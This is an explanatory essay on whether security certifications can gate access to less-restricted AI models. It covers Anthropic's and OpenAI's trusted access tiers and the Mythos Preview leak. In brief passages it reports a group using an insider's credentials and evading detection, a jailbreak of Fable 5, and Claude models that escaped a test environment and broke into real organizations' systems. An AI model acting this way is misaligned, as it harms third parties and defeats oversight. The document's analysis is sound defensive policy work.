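# Security certification as a condition of access to dangerous AI capabilities

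## Less-restricted AI models and what a security certificate says

A security certification is a formal finding, valid for a stated scope and period, that an organization has required security measures in place. Government departments and large companies often ask suppliers for one before trusting them with sensitive data. AI developers now face a similar decision about their customers, because some models are good enough at breaking into software, or at advanced biology, that the developers will not offer those abilities to everyone. Approved organizations can get a *less-restricted model*, a version with looser safeguards against cyber or biological misuse than the public one. The developer's scheme for approving these users is a *trusted access program*, and the conditions for entering and staying in it are the *access rule*. Certification is an obvious condition to include because someone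 else has already checked the organization's security measures.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, on November 9, 2026. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

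The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model and look for dangerous requests. When they flag a request to Fable 5.2, most Claude applications pass it to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores for the previous pair, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding ability. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Those two were also a single model, so the safeguards presumably lowered Fable 5.1's score.

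Anthropic says it fears that people would use the unrestricted abilities for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some evidence on the biological risk from the model's system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with each release. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) reported that they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. That is their own estimate, and graders have not yet scored any submission above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The exercise is therefore better evidence that the model speeds up research than that it provides a workable route to a weapon. Legitimate biologists also want faster research, which is why Anthropic did not withhold the capability from everyone.

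### Why defenders need the blocked work

In cybersecurity the overlap between good and bad uses is easier to see, because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. When Anthropic described the classifiers for Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited use* covers ransomware, malware development and sabotage of physical systems such as power or water. Fable 5 blocks all of it, although defenders regularly use a few of the listed techniques, such as slipping past antivirus software.
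- *High-risk dual use* covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses) and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw). Fable 5 blocks this too.
- *Low-risk dual use* covers work such as scanning publicly reachable systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow most of it, but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests slip through.
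- *Benign use* covers fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to incidents and taking malware apart to see how it works. Fable 5 allows this, apart from false alarms.

The second group is the reason trusted access programs exist. A defender with a long list of suspected flaws often needs a working exploit to learn which ones an attacker could use, and therefore which to fix first. An attacker wants the same exploit. Anthropic describes the difference as one of context, meaning who is asking and what permission they have. A classifier has only the request to go on, so it can't check that a bank really signed the contract under which a tester is attacking its servers. Anthropic therefore expected to keep blocking this group until it had better ways to limit access to people it knew to be acting in good faith.

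The restrictions have changed since then. Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's safeguards for that version still redirected requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and searches for flaws in compiled programs.

Some defenders can also benefit without direct access to a less-restricted model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) puts the greatest risk where a user has direct access and can try to steer the model toward harm. A product that runs the model in the background and gives the customer only a suggested patch carries much less risk. This seems right, and it means many ordinary companies don't need direct access. But a penetration tester's job is to direct the attack, so somebody still has to decide whether to grant that person access.

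### The three questions in an access rule

Any access rule has to ask three things about an applicant:

1. Who is the applicant?
2. What will the applicant do with the model?
3. Can the applicant keep the access from others?

Security teams apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which asks them to verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security measures.

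An applicant can pass any two of these questions and fail the other, so they should not be folded into one judgment about whether an organization is "trustworthy". A criminal group applying in the name of a real security firm may describe the work flawlessly and guard its computers well, but its answer to the first question is false. A real firm with well-secured systems may have an approved tester who uses the model to break into a competitor's systems. This is *misuse*, harmful use by someone whose access the developer approved, and it falls under the second question. A hospital's security team may have honest staff and a legitimate purpose, but an outsider may steal its login details. This is *compromise*, in which an outsider, or an insider without authorization, gains use of systems, data or credentials, and only the third question covers it.

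A security certificate bears mainly on the third question. Assessors look at how staff log in, who can reach which systems, how quickly the organization repairs known flaws and what it does after a break-in. A certificate also bears slightly on the first question, because it names the organization and many schemes expect background checks on staff. It hardly bears on the second, because an assessor examining login procedures has no reason to ask whether a system's owner has consented to a planned penetration test.

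### From a security measure to a certificate

In security certification, a *control* is a specific security measure. One example is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key, on top of a password. Other examples are background checks on new employees and a rule that departing staff lose their accounts within three days.

Suppose a developer requires multi-factor authentication and an applicant has to show that it complies. The cheapest evidence is an *attestation*, the organization's own signed statement that it meets the requirement. Nobody else need have looked. (Accountants use the word almost the other way round. For them an attestation is the outside examiner's work, and the company's own statement is an "assertion".)

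A *third-party assessment* is stronger evidence. An accredited outside firm checks the control, for instance by inspecting the login settings or testing a sample of accounts. The applicant usually chooses and pays this firm, and assessment firms often sell advice as well. FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, recently stopped calling such firms "Third-Party Assessment Organizations" (3PAOs). FedRAMP (2026) attributes the change partly to confusion caused by the same organizations assessing some customers and advising others.

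An organization that passes the assessment may receive a *certificate*, a document that records the formal finding. The certificate covers only the systems inside the *assessment boundary*. If the boundary includes a company's customer database but not its research laptops, the certificate is not evidence of how people log in to the laptops. The certificate also lasts only for a set *validity period*. An organization that turns off multi-factor authentication the day after the assessment may still hold a valid certificate for months, unless the scheme has a way to detect the change.

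Four schemes matter most for access to AI models:

- **FedRAMP** certifies a specific cloud product for use by federal agencies, normally after an independent assessment that the provider repeats every year. The program called its approval "authorization" until 2026 and changed the word to avoid confusion with an "Authorization to Operate", a separate approval, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) recounts.
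- **CMMC**, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the US Defense Department's program for checking the security of its contractors. The department suspended the program's third-party stage on July 13, 2026 and kept the self-assessments in force, according to a Department of War notice (2026) issued under the name the department has also used since 2025.
- **SOC 2** is an independent accountant's report on the controls with which a service company protects its systems and its customers' data. A Type I report tests whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly between three and twelve months.
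- **ISO/IEC 27001** is an international standard for how an organization manages information security, from identifying its risks to choosing and reviewing its controls. A certification body audits the organization against the standard and issues a certificate, normally for three years with a smaller audit each year.

Unlike the others, SOC 2 ends in an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate, so strictly speaking nobody is "SOC 2 certified". But companies show the report to customers for the same purpose as a certificate, and an access rule would use it the same way.

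### What one SOC 2 report asserts

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about thirty people that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. In its work, it receives confidential information from outside partners, sometimes including the existence of unannounced models. An AI developer might well want to know about METR's security, and METR's *System and Organization Controls Report*, a SOC 2 Type 1 report, is a good example of what the developer would receive.

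The title narrows the subject to METR's "Production Inspect Action Platform", the system on which METR runs automated tests of AI models, and to one date, August 1, 2025. The boundary includes the platform's login-protected interfaces, the machines that run the tests, the stored results and a proxy service for reaching AI models. It excludes developer sandboxes (separate areas where engineers try things out), non-production accounts and the controls of Amazon Web Services, the cloud company that hosts the platform and guards the physical servers. The boundary matters for a decision about model access because a METR researcher who called a less-restricted model from a developer sandbox, rather than through the platform, would be working outside it.

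METR's management describes the platform, sets out its security commitments and lists the controls it has chosen to meet them. Insight Assurance, the outside auditor, gives an opinion on that description and on the design of those controls, using general criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion, for example, is that users lose their credentials once they are no longer authorized. METR addresses this with quarterly access reviews and a checklist for departing employees, and elsewhere sets a three-day limit for removing a leaver's access. Another company could meet the same criterion with different controls, so two clean SOC 2 reports may describe different protections.

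The central finding is that METR's controls were "suitably designed" to give "reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its security commitments. In auditing, reasonable assurance means a high level of confidence but not certainty, and the auditor lists human error and deliberate circumvention among the reasons it can't be certain. The finding holds "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if Amazon's controls did too. Because this was a Type I audit, Insight Assurance judged whether a three-day limit and a checklist for closing departing employees' accounts would be adequate if people followed them. A Type II auditor would also have checked when the accounts of a sample of former employees were closed.

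Insight Assurance signed the opinion on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after August 1, the date it describes. In a section on changes since then, METR says it moved its main internal service from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. METR also reports no significant incidents in that period, but this is management's statement and not part of the auditor's opinion. None of this is a criticism of METR or its auditor, and the conditions and exclusions are mostly standard wording.

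An AI developer reviewing an application from an organization like METR would have this document, or a stronger one from FedRAMP, CMMC or an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor, along with anything else it requested. The question is whether the developer can use formal security certification to decide which organizations should receive a less-restricted model, and what an access rule would have to add where certification is not enough.

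## Listing what the access rule must prevent

A developer has to decide which failures it wants to prevent before it can judge whether a certificate is good enough. Access can go wrong in at least six ways. The applicant may lie about who it is, or an approved employee may use the model to do harm. Someone may steal an employee's credentials, or get in through a contractor or supplier. The organization may resell the model or build it into a product, and a government may compel it to share its access. Certification is a good defense against stolen credentials and a partial one against careless suppliers, but it does little to prevent the rest.

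### Access that the developer can take back

In all six cases, people send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive answers. They never hold the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the developer can stop serving them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, as five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) recounted in a letter to the administration. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on June 26, and the order ended on June 30.

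Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model on their own hardware, strip out the safeguards and pass on copies. But customers who never hold the weights can't lose them, so protecting the weights is a job for the developer's own security rather than the access rule.

Withdrawing access reduces the harm from admitting the wrong user, but doesn't undo it. The developer first has to notice that something is wrong, and it can't recall an exploit that the model has already written. A user may also collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) names this as one risk if the Chinese government had access to Mythos.

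### The six failures and the controls that address them

FedRAMP has traditionally drawn its requirements from Special Publication 800-53, a large catalogue of controls by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CMMC's middle level, for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, uses the 110 requirements in NIST's shorter Special Publication 800-171. The table compares these two sets of requirements with the six failures. A "yes" applies only to systems inside the assessment boundary.

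| Failure | Type | Controls that bear on it | FedRAMP-style requirements | CMMC-style requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False applicant | Neither: the approval itself is mistaken | Business registration, identity documents, proof of control over the company's email domain | Barely. The certificate names a provider, but an impostor can cite it | Barely, for the same reason |
| Approved employee does harm | Misuse | Background checks, written permission for each test, logs tied to a named person, review of requests | Partly: screening, logs and insider-threat training, but no test of whether a use of the model is harmful | Partly, with the same gap |
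| Stolen credentials | Compromise | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, short-lived keys, company-controlled devices | Yes | Yes, although the multi-factor authentication need not resist phishing |
| Contractor or supplier with access | Usually compromise | Separate accounts for outside staff, access only to what each person needs, the same rules for every supplier | Yes, for suppliers to the certified cloud service | Partly: subcontractors need their own CMMC status if they handle the protected information |
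| Resale or embedding in a product | Misuse, or compromise by a customer | Contract terms, approval of each product, limits on who can prompt the model | No | No |
| Government compels sharing | Compromise, possibly with the company's help | Checks on ownership, location and applicable law | Mostly no, although supplier reviews can consider foreign control | No. The Defense Department examines foreign ownership separately when it clears companies for classified work |

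Two dangers fall outside the table. The first is that someone bypasses the safeguards on the public version. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that shortly before the June order, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 into giving restricted information about cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. Stricter checks on Mythos applicants would not have prevented it, because anyone could use Fable.

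The other danger is that the model itself does the damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and broke into the systems of three real organizations. An honest customer could have the same accident. Limits on outbound network connections would reduce the risk, and both government programs include some.

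### Stolen credentials and the assessment boundary

The row on stolen credentials provides the best argument for certification, because someone stealing access to a less-restricted model faces much the same obstacles as someone stealing government files.

Assessors draw the boundary of an assessment around government information, but the customer may use the model from outside that boundary. For example, a defense contractor might keep its engineering drawings on a closely guarded network, while its penetration testers reach a less-restricted model from separate laptops that hold no drawings. The contractor could earn a CMMC certificate for the network without an assessor ever examining the laptops. A developer that accepts certificates therefore has to check whether the boundary includes the devices, accounts and keys that its customer will use to reach the model.

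### The Mythos Preview case

The best-known failure so far came through a supplier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Project Glasswing, a program announced at the same time, gave selected organizations the model for defensive security work. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Glasswing had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organizations received access.

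Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed only part of this, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems, and that it uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform rather than to the production systems that serve Anthropic's models.

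Everything else comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes that reporting more fully. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined this person's credentials with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to locate Mythos. It then avoided offensive cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice. The unnamed source also claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

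The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that it had access to Mythos. The evidence for exactly how it got in, and for its claimed access to the other models, is much weaker.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, and it is unclear when the access ended. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on April 23 in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group still had access. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, says the group had access for two weeks before losing it. Two weeks from April 7 is April 21, the day Bloomberg published, so Anthropic may have learned of the problem from a journalist, though no source confirms this.

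On this account, the case was a compromise without any known misuse. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* mentions use for simple tasks such as creating websites. An insider apparently helped, which made the compromise unusual. Multi-factor authentication stops a stranger who has stolen a password, but a worker who wants to let friends in can complete the second step for them.

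### Whose certificate would have covered it?

Certificates held by launch partners such as JPMorgan Chase and Cisco would have made no difference, because the reported route ran through a contractor that helped Anthropic evaluate its models. A rule that applied only to Anthropic's customers would not have covered that contractor.

A certificate held by Anthropic would have helped only if it covered the vendor's environment. Audits often exclude suppliers. METR's SOC 2 report, for example, excludes Amazon Web Services' controls. An auditor might still have checked whether Anthropic reviewed its vendors' security, but that is much less thorough than inspecting the vendor's accounts.

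The only other certificate that could have been relevant is the contractor's own, and again only if its boundary included the environment where its staff worked on Anthropic's models. The news accounts do not name the contractor, so outsiders can't check whether it held one. If it did, SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 is more plausible than FedRAMP or CMMC. FedRAMP would have been a poor fit unless the firm sold a cloud service to federal agencies, and CMMC would have applied only if it did defense work.

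A careful assessor at the contractor could have checked whether an evaluator's account could reach models the evaluator was not assigned to test, and whether the login worked from a device the contractor did not control. A yes to either would have pointed to the weakness that the group reportedly used. But no assessment of the contractor would have prevented the leak at Mercor, a different company.

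The chain may go back further. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and blames LiteLLM's own breach on allegedly fake security credentials from Delve, a compliance company. That account overstates the credentials' role. A false certificate may give customers less reason to look for a weakness, but it does not let an attacker in.

Anthropic has since closed part of this gap on the customer side. If an organization relies on outside testers, Anthropic now wants the testing firm to apply for access itself. A developer should hold its own vendors to the same standard, because those vendors may get access to a model before any customer does.

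### Approved staff who do harm

Even perfect supplier controls would not remove the risk from people who are supposed to have access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the roughly 40 companies then using it, and that a leak "was bound to happen". His number of users was a guess, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of abusing or giving away access, independently of the others. With 2,000 users, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 18%. With 75 users, the limit Anthropic sets for organizations doing penetration testing, it is about 0.75%. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, but for any small rate, cutting the number of users reduces the risk nearly in proportion.

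FedRAMP and CMMC both address insider threats by requiring background checks, logs that trace actions to individuals, and training in how to recognize a colleague who may be a threat. But both programs exist to protect government information, so these measures are aimed mainly at insiders who steal, alter or leak it.

An approved tester can use the model to attack a competitor's systems without doing any of that. The tester logs in properly from an approved laptop and opens no file that is off limits, and the employer loses no data. Every control in the CMMC assessment could work as designed while this happens. The logs might later identify the tester, but only if somebody compared the target with a list of systems the firm had permission to attack. Neither program requires that check, so a developer would have to ask for it separately or watch for suspicious requests itself.

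This is the largest gap in the table because the developer's main concern is harmful use. Compromise matters mostly because it can lead to harmful use by a stranger.

### Governments that compel access

One organization has already lost access over the concern in the last row of the table. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, joined Project Glasswing in early June 2026. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to WIRED for a report excerpted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. SK Telecom denies any ties to China.

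The carrier's direct business there is tiny. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven employees. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other sectors. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos access in the same expansion. Even a flawless security certificate would not have resolved the concern, because officials objected to the company's connections rather than its security.

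The dispute was also partly about who gets to approve applicants. Anthropic had submitted 111 organizations for government approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling the authorities, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

It is much less clear that China gained anything. One person told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but did not say which organization or how. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the June order.

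By October 2026, Anthropic's possible reasons for refusing an applicant included the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities and the risk of compelled access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might repurpose what they receive. These seem like the right things to examine. An applicant's promise not to share access is weak evidence, because the company may be unable to keep it once its government orders otherwise. The developer has to find out who owns the company, where its staff work and which governments can give it orders.

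## What AI developers check before they grant access

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants who they are and what security work they do, and both set rules for how approved users log in. Neither company requires a security certificate in its published instructions. Anthropic lets some applicants submit one as evidence, but it always accepts alternatives, and it otherwise relies on the applicant's signed statement for most of the controls it wants.

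### From chosen partners to open applications

When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic had no application form and chose the roughly 50 participating organizations itself. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Companies this well known do not need a business registration number to prove they exist. On June 2 Anthropic opened the program to 150 more organizations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access.

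Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company did not release more widely because that required safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to block defenders' work. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had built such safeguards. In the meantime, it planned to scale up its Cyber Verification Program, which at the time loosened safeguards only on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The expanded program would give many more organizations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

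Choosing partners by hand also gave the developers influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm left out of Glasswing might lose business to a rival that was included, and had no published standard to meet to gain access.

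Until October 6, Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to some verified US organizations, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. That day, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access and invited security teams to apply. The new program absorbed Glasswing, whose members move to the top tier without applying again.

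### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The table shows the program as Anthropic described it at the start of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming that suspected flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
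| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login controls attested | Multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | The same, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; none from December 15, 2026 | Instructions conflict (see below) | Instructions conflict (see below) |
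| Other controls attested | None | Company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, limits on outbound network connections, background checks | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | None |

Red Team Access allows most of the high-risk dual-use work that Anthropic blocks for the public. Anthropic still blocks some requests in every tier, including those for denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfer systems. A power company that only wants to defend its own network belongs in the Defense tier.

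Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and business registration number, and an owner or administrator of the company's Claude account must submit the application. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is enough time to compare a business registration with an email domain but hardly enough to inspect applicants' laptops.

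The Defense tier's lack of a user limit matters more on Claude's Team plan than on its larger Enterprise plan, where an administrator can give access to the security staff alone. On the Team plan, every user gets access, so a firm with 40 accounts and three security specialists would loosen the safeguards for all 40 people. The tier still excludes penetration testing and exploit development, which limits the damage any one of them could do.

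Anthropic is stricter about users in the higher tiers. A company can add only members of the team it named in its application, and every account administrator takes a seat. A company with ten administrators would have 65 of its 75 seats left for testers. Counting administrators is sensible because they can give others access even if they never run a test.

### Does Red Team Access allow API keys?

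A company's software usually identifies itself to an AI model with an *API key*, a long secret string. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it expires or the company cancels it. If keys must be replaced every seven days and thefts are spread evenly over the week, a stolen key would work for three and a half days on average, which may be longer than a thief with an automated attack ready would need.

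As a replacement, Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the customer's own login system confirms the identity of a piece of software. *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that the software then receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. A thief can still steal that credential, but has much less time to use it.

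Anthropic's instructions for the two higher tiers contradict each other. In the application section, Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days. In the setup steps for the Claude Console, where customers manage their API access, it says that the same tiers "need API keys turned off".

The rule in the setup steps is very probably the one that applies. A Console workspace stays inactive until it meets the program's requirements, so a company that kept its seven-day keys would have an approval it couldn't use. The October instructions also support this reading. In them, Anthropic gave only Defense Access, the lowest tier, until December 15 to stop using keys, and it would be strange to ban keys there while allowing them in the tiers for penetration testing. When the system rejects a login, Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude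 Console* tells users to check their single sign-on session or federated token, without mentioning API keys.

The seven-day wording may be left over from earlier rules, or it may describe a minimum for the company's keys in general. Applicants can check this in a separate help article, *CVP Security Requirements*, where Anthropic sets out the details for each tier. Until they have checked, Red Team applicants should plan to work without API keys.

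### Where a certificate helps an applicant

Anthropic asks for different evidence depending on the tier and the kind of applicant. All applicants describe their work and attest to the controls for their tier. The next table shows what else they must provide.

| Applicant | Additional evidence | Where certification enters |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | None beyond identity verification | Nowhere |
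| In-house red team | Proof of a security program, details of the team, evidence of its skill, confirmation that someone authorizes each test | ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 Type II is one way to prove the security program |
| Established testing firm | One recognized mark of standing in the industry | FedRAMP assessor status is one of the accepted marks |
| Smaller testing firm | A year-old business registration, public information about its services, two qualified testers, evidence of recent work | Nowhere |
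| Government red team | Details of the team, evidence of its skill, confirmation that someone authorizes each test | Nowhere |
| Specialized Access | Permission to test critical systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not let the team do | Nowhere in the published list |

An in-house red team can prove its organization's security program with any one of the following:

- a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report;
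- the cybersecurity section of the organization's latest annual report;
- a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least 12 months;
- for operators of critical infrastructure, a security obligation that applies to their sector.

A SOC 2 Type II report rests on an outside accountant's tests, while an annual report contains management's own description of the company's security. Listed US companies must publish an annual report and can face legal action for misleading investors, but no outsider has to check how employees log in. A bug bounty shows that a company will pay for reports of flaws, usually in its products or websites, so it is weak evidence about the security of the red team's laptops.

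Anthropic probably asks for one of these documents to establish that the applicant is a real organization with people responsible for security. It accepts any of them, so it can't be relying on them to show that particular controls exist. All the options establish this reasonably well, and a listed company can apply with the annual report it already has. If so, the rule seems oddly strict about SOC 2. A Type I report like METR's would not meet the stated requirement, even though an auditor examined the design of METR's controls and nobody has to examine the controls described in an annual report.

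The published instructions also don't require the certificate to cover the systems from which the team will use Claude. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the applicant's and prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's website. Those checks can expose a borrowed or forged certificate, but they would not reveal that a genuine certificate covers only the customer database.

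Testing firms do not have to show any certificate for their own security. An established firm needs only one of these:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws;
- full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association;
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw;
- an accreditation for testing, such as CREST, the British government's CHECK scheme or FedRAMP assessor status.

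All of these concern the firm's skill or its standing among other security firms. FedRAMP is on the list only because it recognizes some firms as competent to assess *other* companies' cloud services, which doesn't show that those firms keep their own systems secure.

An outside testing firm has to prove less about its security than a bank's in-house team does, presumably because Anthropic is more worried about whether the firm is genuine. A bank is easy to identify, but a criminal group can put up a website and call itself a penetration testing company. Industry registries help to tell real testing firms from impostors. The firm's own security still depends on the controls it attests to, which are the same as the bank's. The lighter requirement may seem backwards, especially after the Mythos Preview case, which reportedly ran through a contractor.

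The route for smaller firms is easier to fake. An impostor could register a business, wait a year and hire two testers who hold an offensive security certification such as OSCP. This certification tests a person's ability to break into systems, so it isn't evidence of how well their employer protects its own. The firm also has to provide a redacted contract, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. A reference is probably the hardest of these to forge if Anthropic contacts the client.

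The accepted evidence does not include FedRAMP certification or CMMC status for any kind of applicant. A defense contractor could still argue that CMMC is its sector's security obligation, since the US government counts the defense industry as a critical infrastructure sector. Anthropic has not said whether it would agree, and the contractor would also need a listing in its sector's registry.

### Checks on what the applicant will do

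Some of Anthropic's requirements address the purpose of the work. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. This is the right thing to ask about, but the team confirms it only once, before it has planned most of the tests. Anthropic therefore learns what procedure the team says it has, but not whether the team will follow it.

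By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on an organization's own systems but not work for its customers. A consultancy that wants to use Claude on a client's network has to register that service separately, describe what the client will receive and name a company officer who approves it. In this arrangement, called a *managed service*, the consultancy's staff operate the model and review everything before the client sees it.

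In October Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. By December it also accepted defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but still not products that let customers write their own prompts. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal, a rule that addresses the risk of resale.

A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Applicants for a higher tier who already qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. A hospital's security team, for example, can start analyzing malware while Anthropic considers whether to let it develop exploits.

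### OpenAI's tiers and contract terms

OpenAI's equivalent program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says that the additional identity and use-case checks work together with its other safeguards, and that it does not expect them to prevent all misuse.

There are two main tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and is open to organizations, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have it as an exception. The tiers also differ in which models' safeguards they relax. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Red.

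OpenAI judges applications on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion concerns benefit, so it could favor the maintainer of a widely used open-source library over a company that has better security but whose work helps only itself. That seems reasonable if the aim is to get the most defense out of a limited number of approvals, but no certificate could show how much an applicant would strengthen cybersecurity for others. A large contract with OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

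The specialized model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval, and OpenAI verifies the organization's security setup before allowing its use. The setup includes a list of permitted internet addresses, so a stolen key should fail unless the thief also routes the request through the organization's network. The list is better evidence than an attestation because OpenAI can see for itself where a request comes from.

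OpenAI made its stronger login settings mandatory for individual members, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security* explains that with a hardware key, the credential never leaves the device, and the key checks that the website is real before logging in, so a fake login page gets nothing useful. The FIDO Alliance develops standards for this kind of login and so has an interest in promoting it, but the technical point is well established.

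OpenAI's instructions name no security certificate that an applicant should hold. Its participant terms, as of August 2026, don't list background checks or company-controlled devices either. They mostly make the customer responsible for the outcome:

- **Truthful information.** The customer warrants that everything in its application is correct and must report material changes. False information is a material breach of the contract.
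- **Credentials.** The customer may give access only to staff who need it, and is responsible for everything done with the approved credentials. It can't share or sell access to others without written consent.
- **Notice.** The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorized use.
- **Suspension.** OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. It can also demand more documents or impose new conditions.
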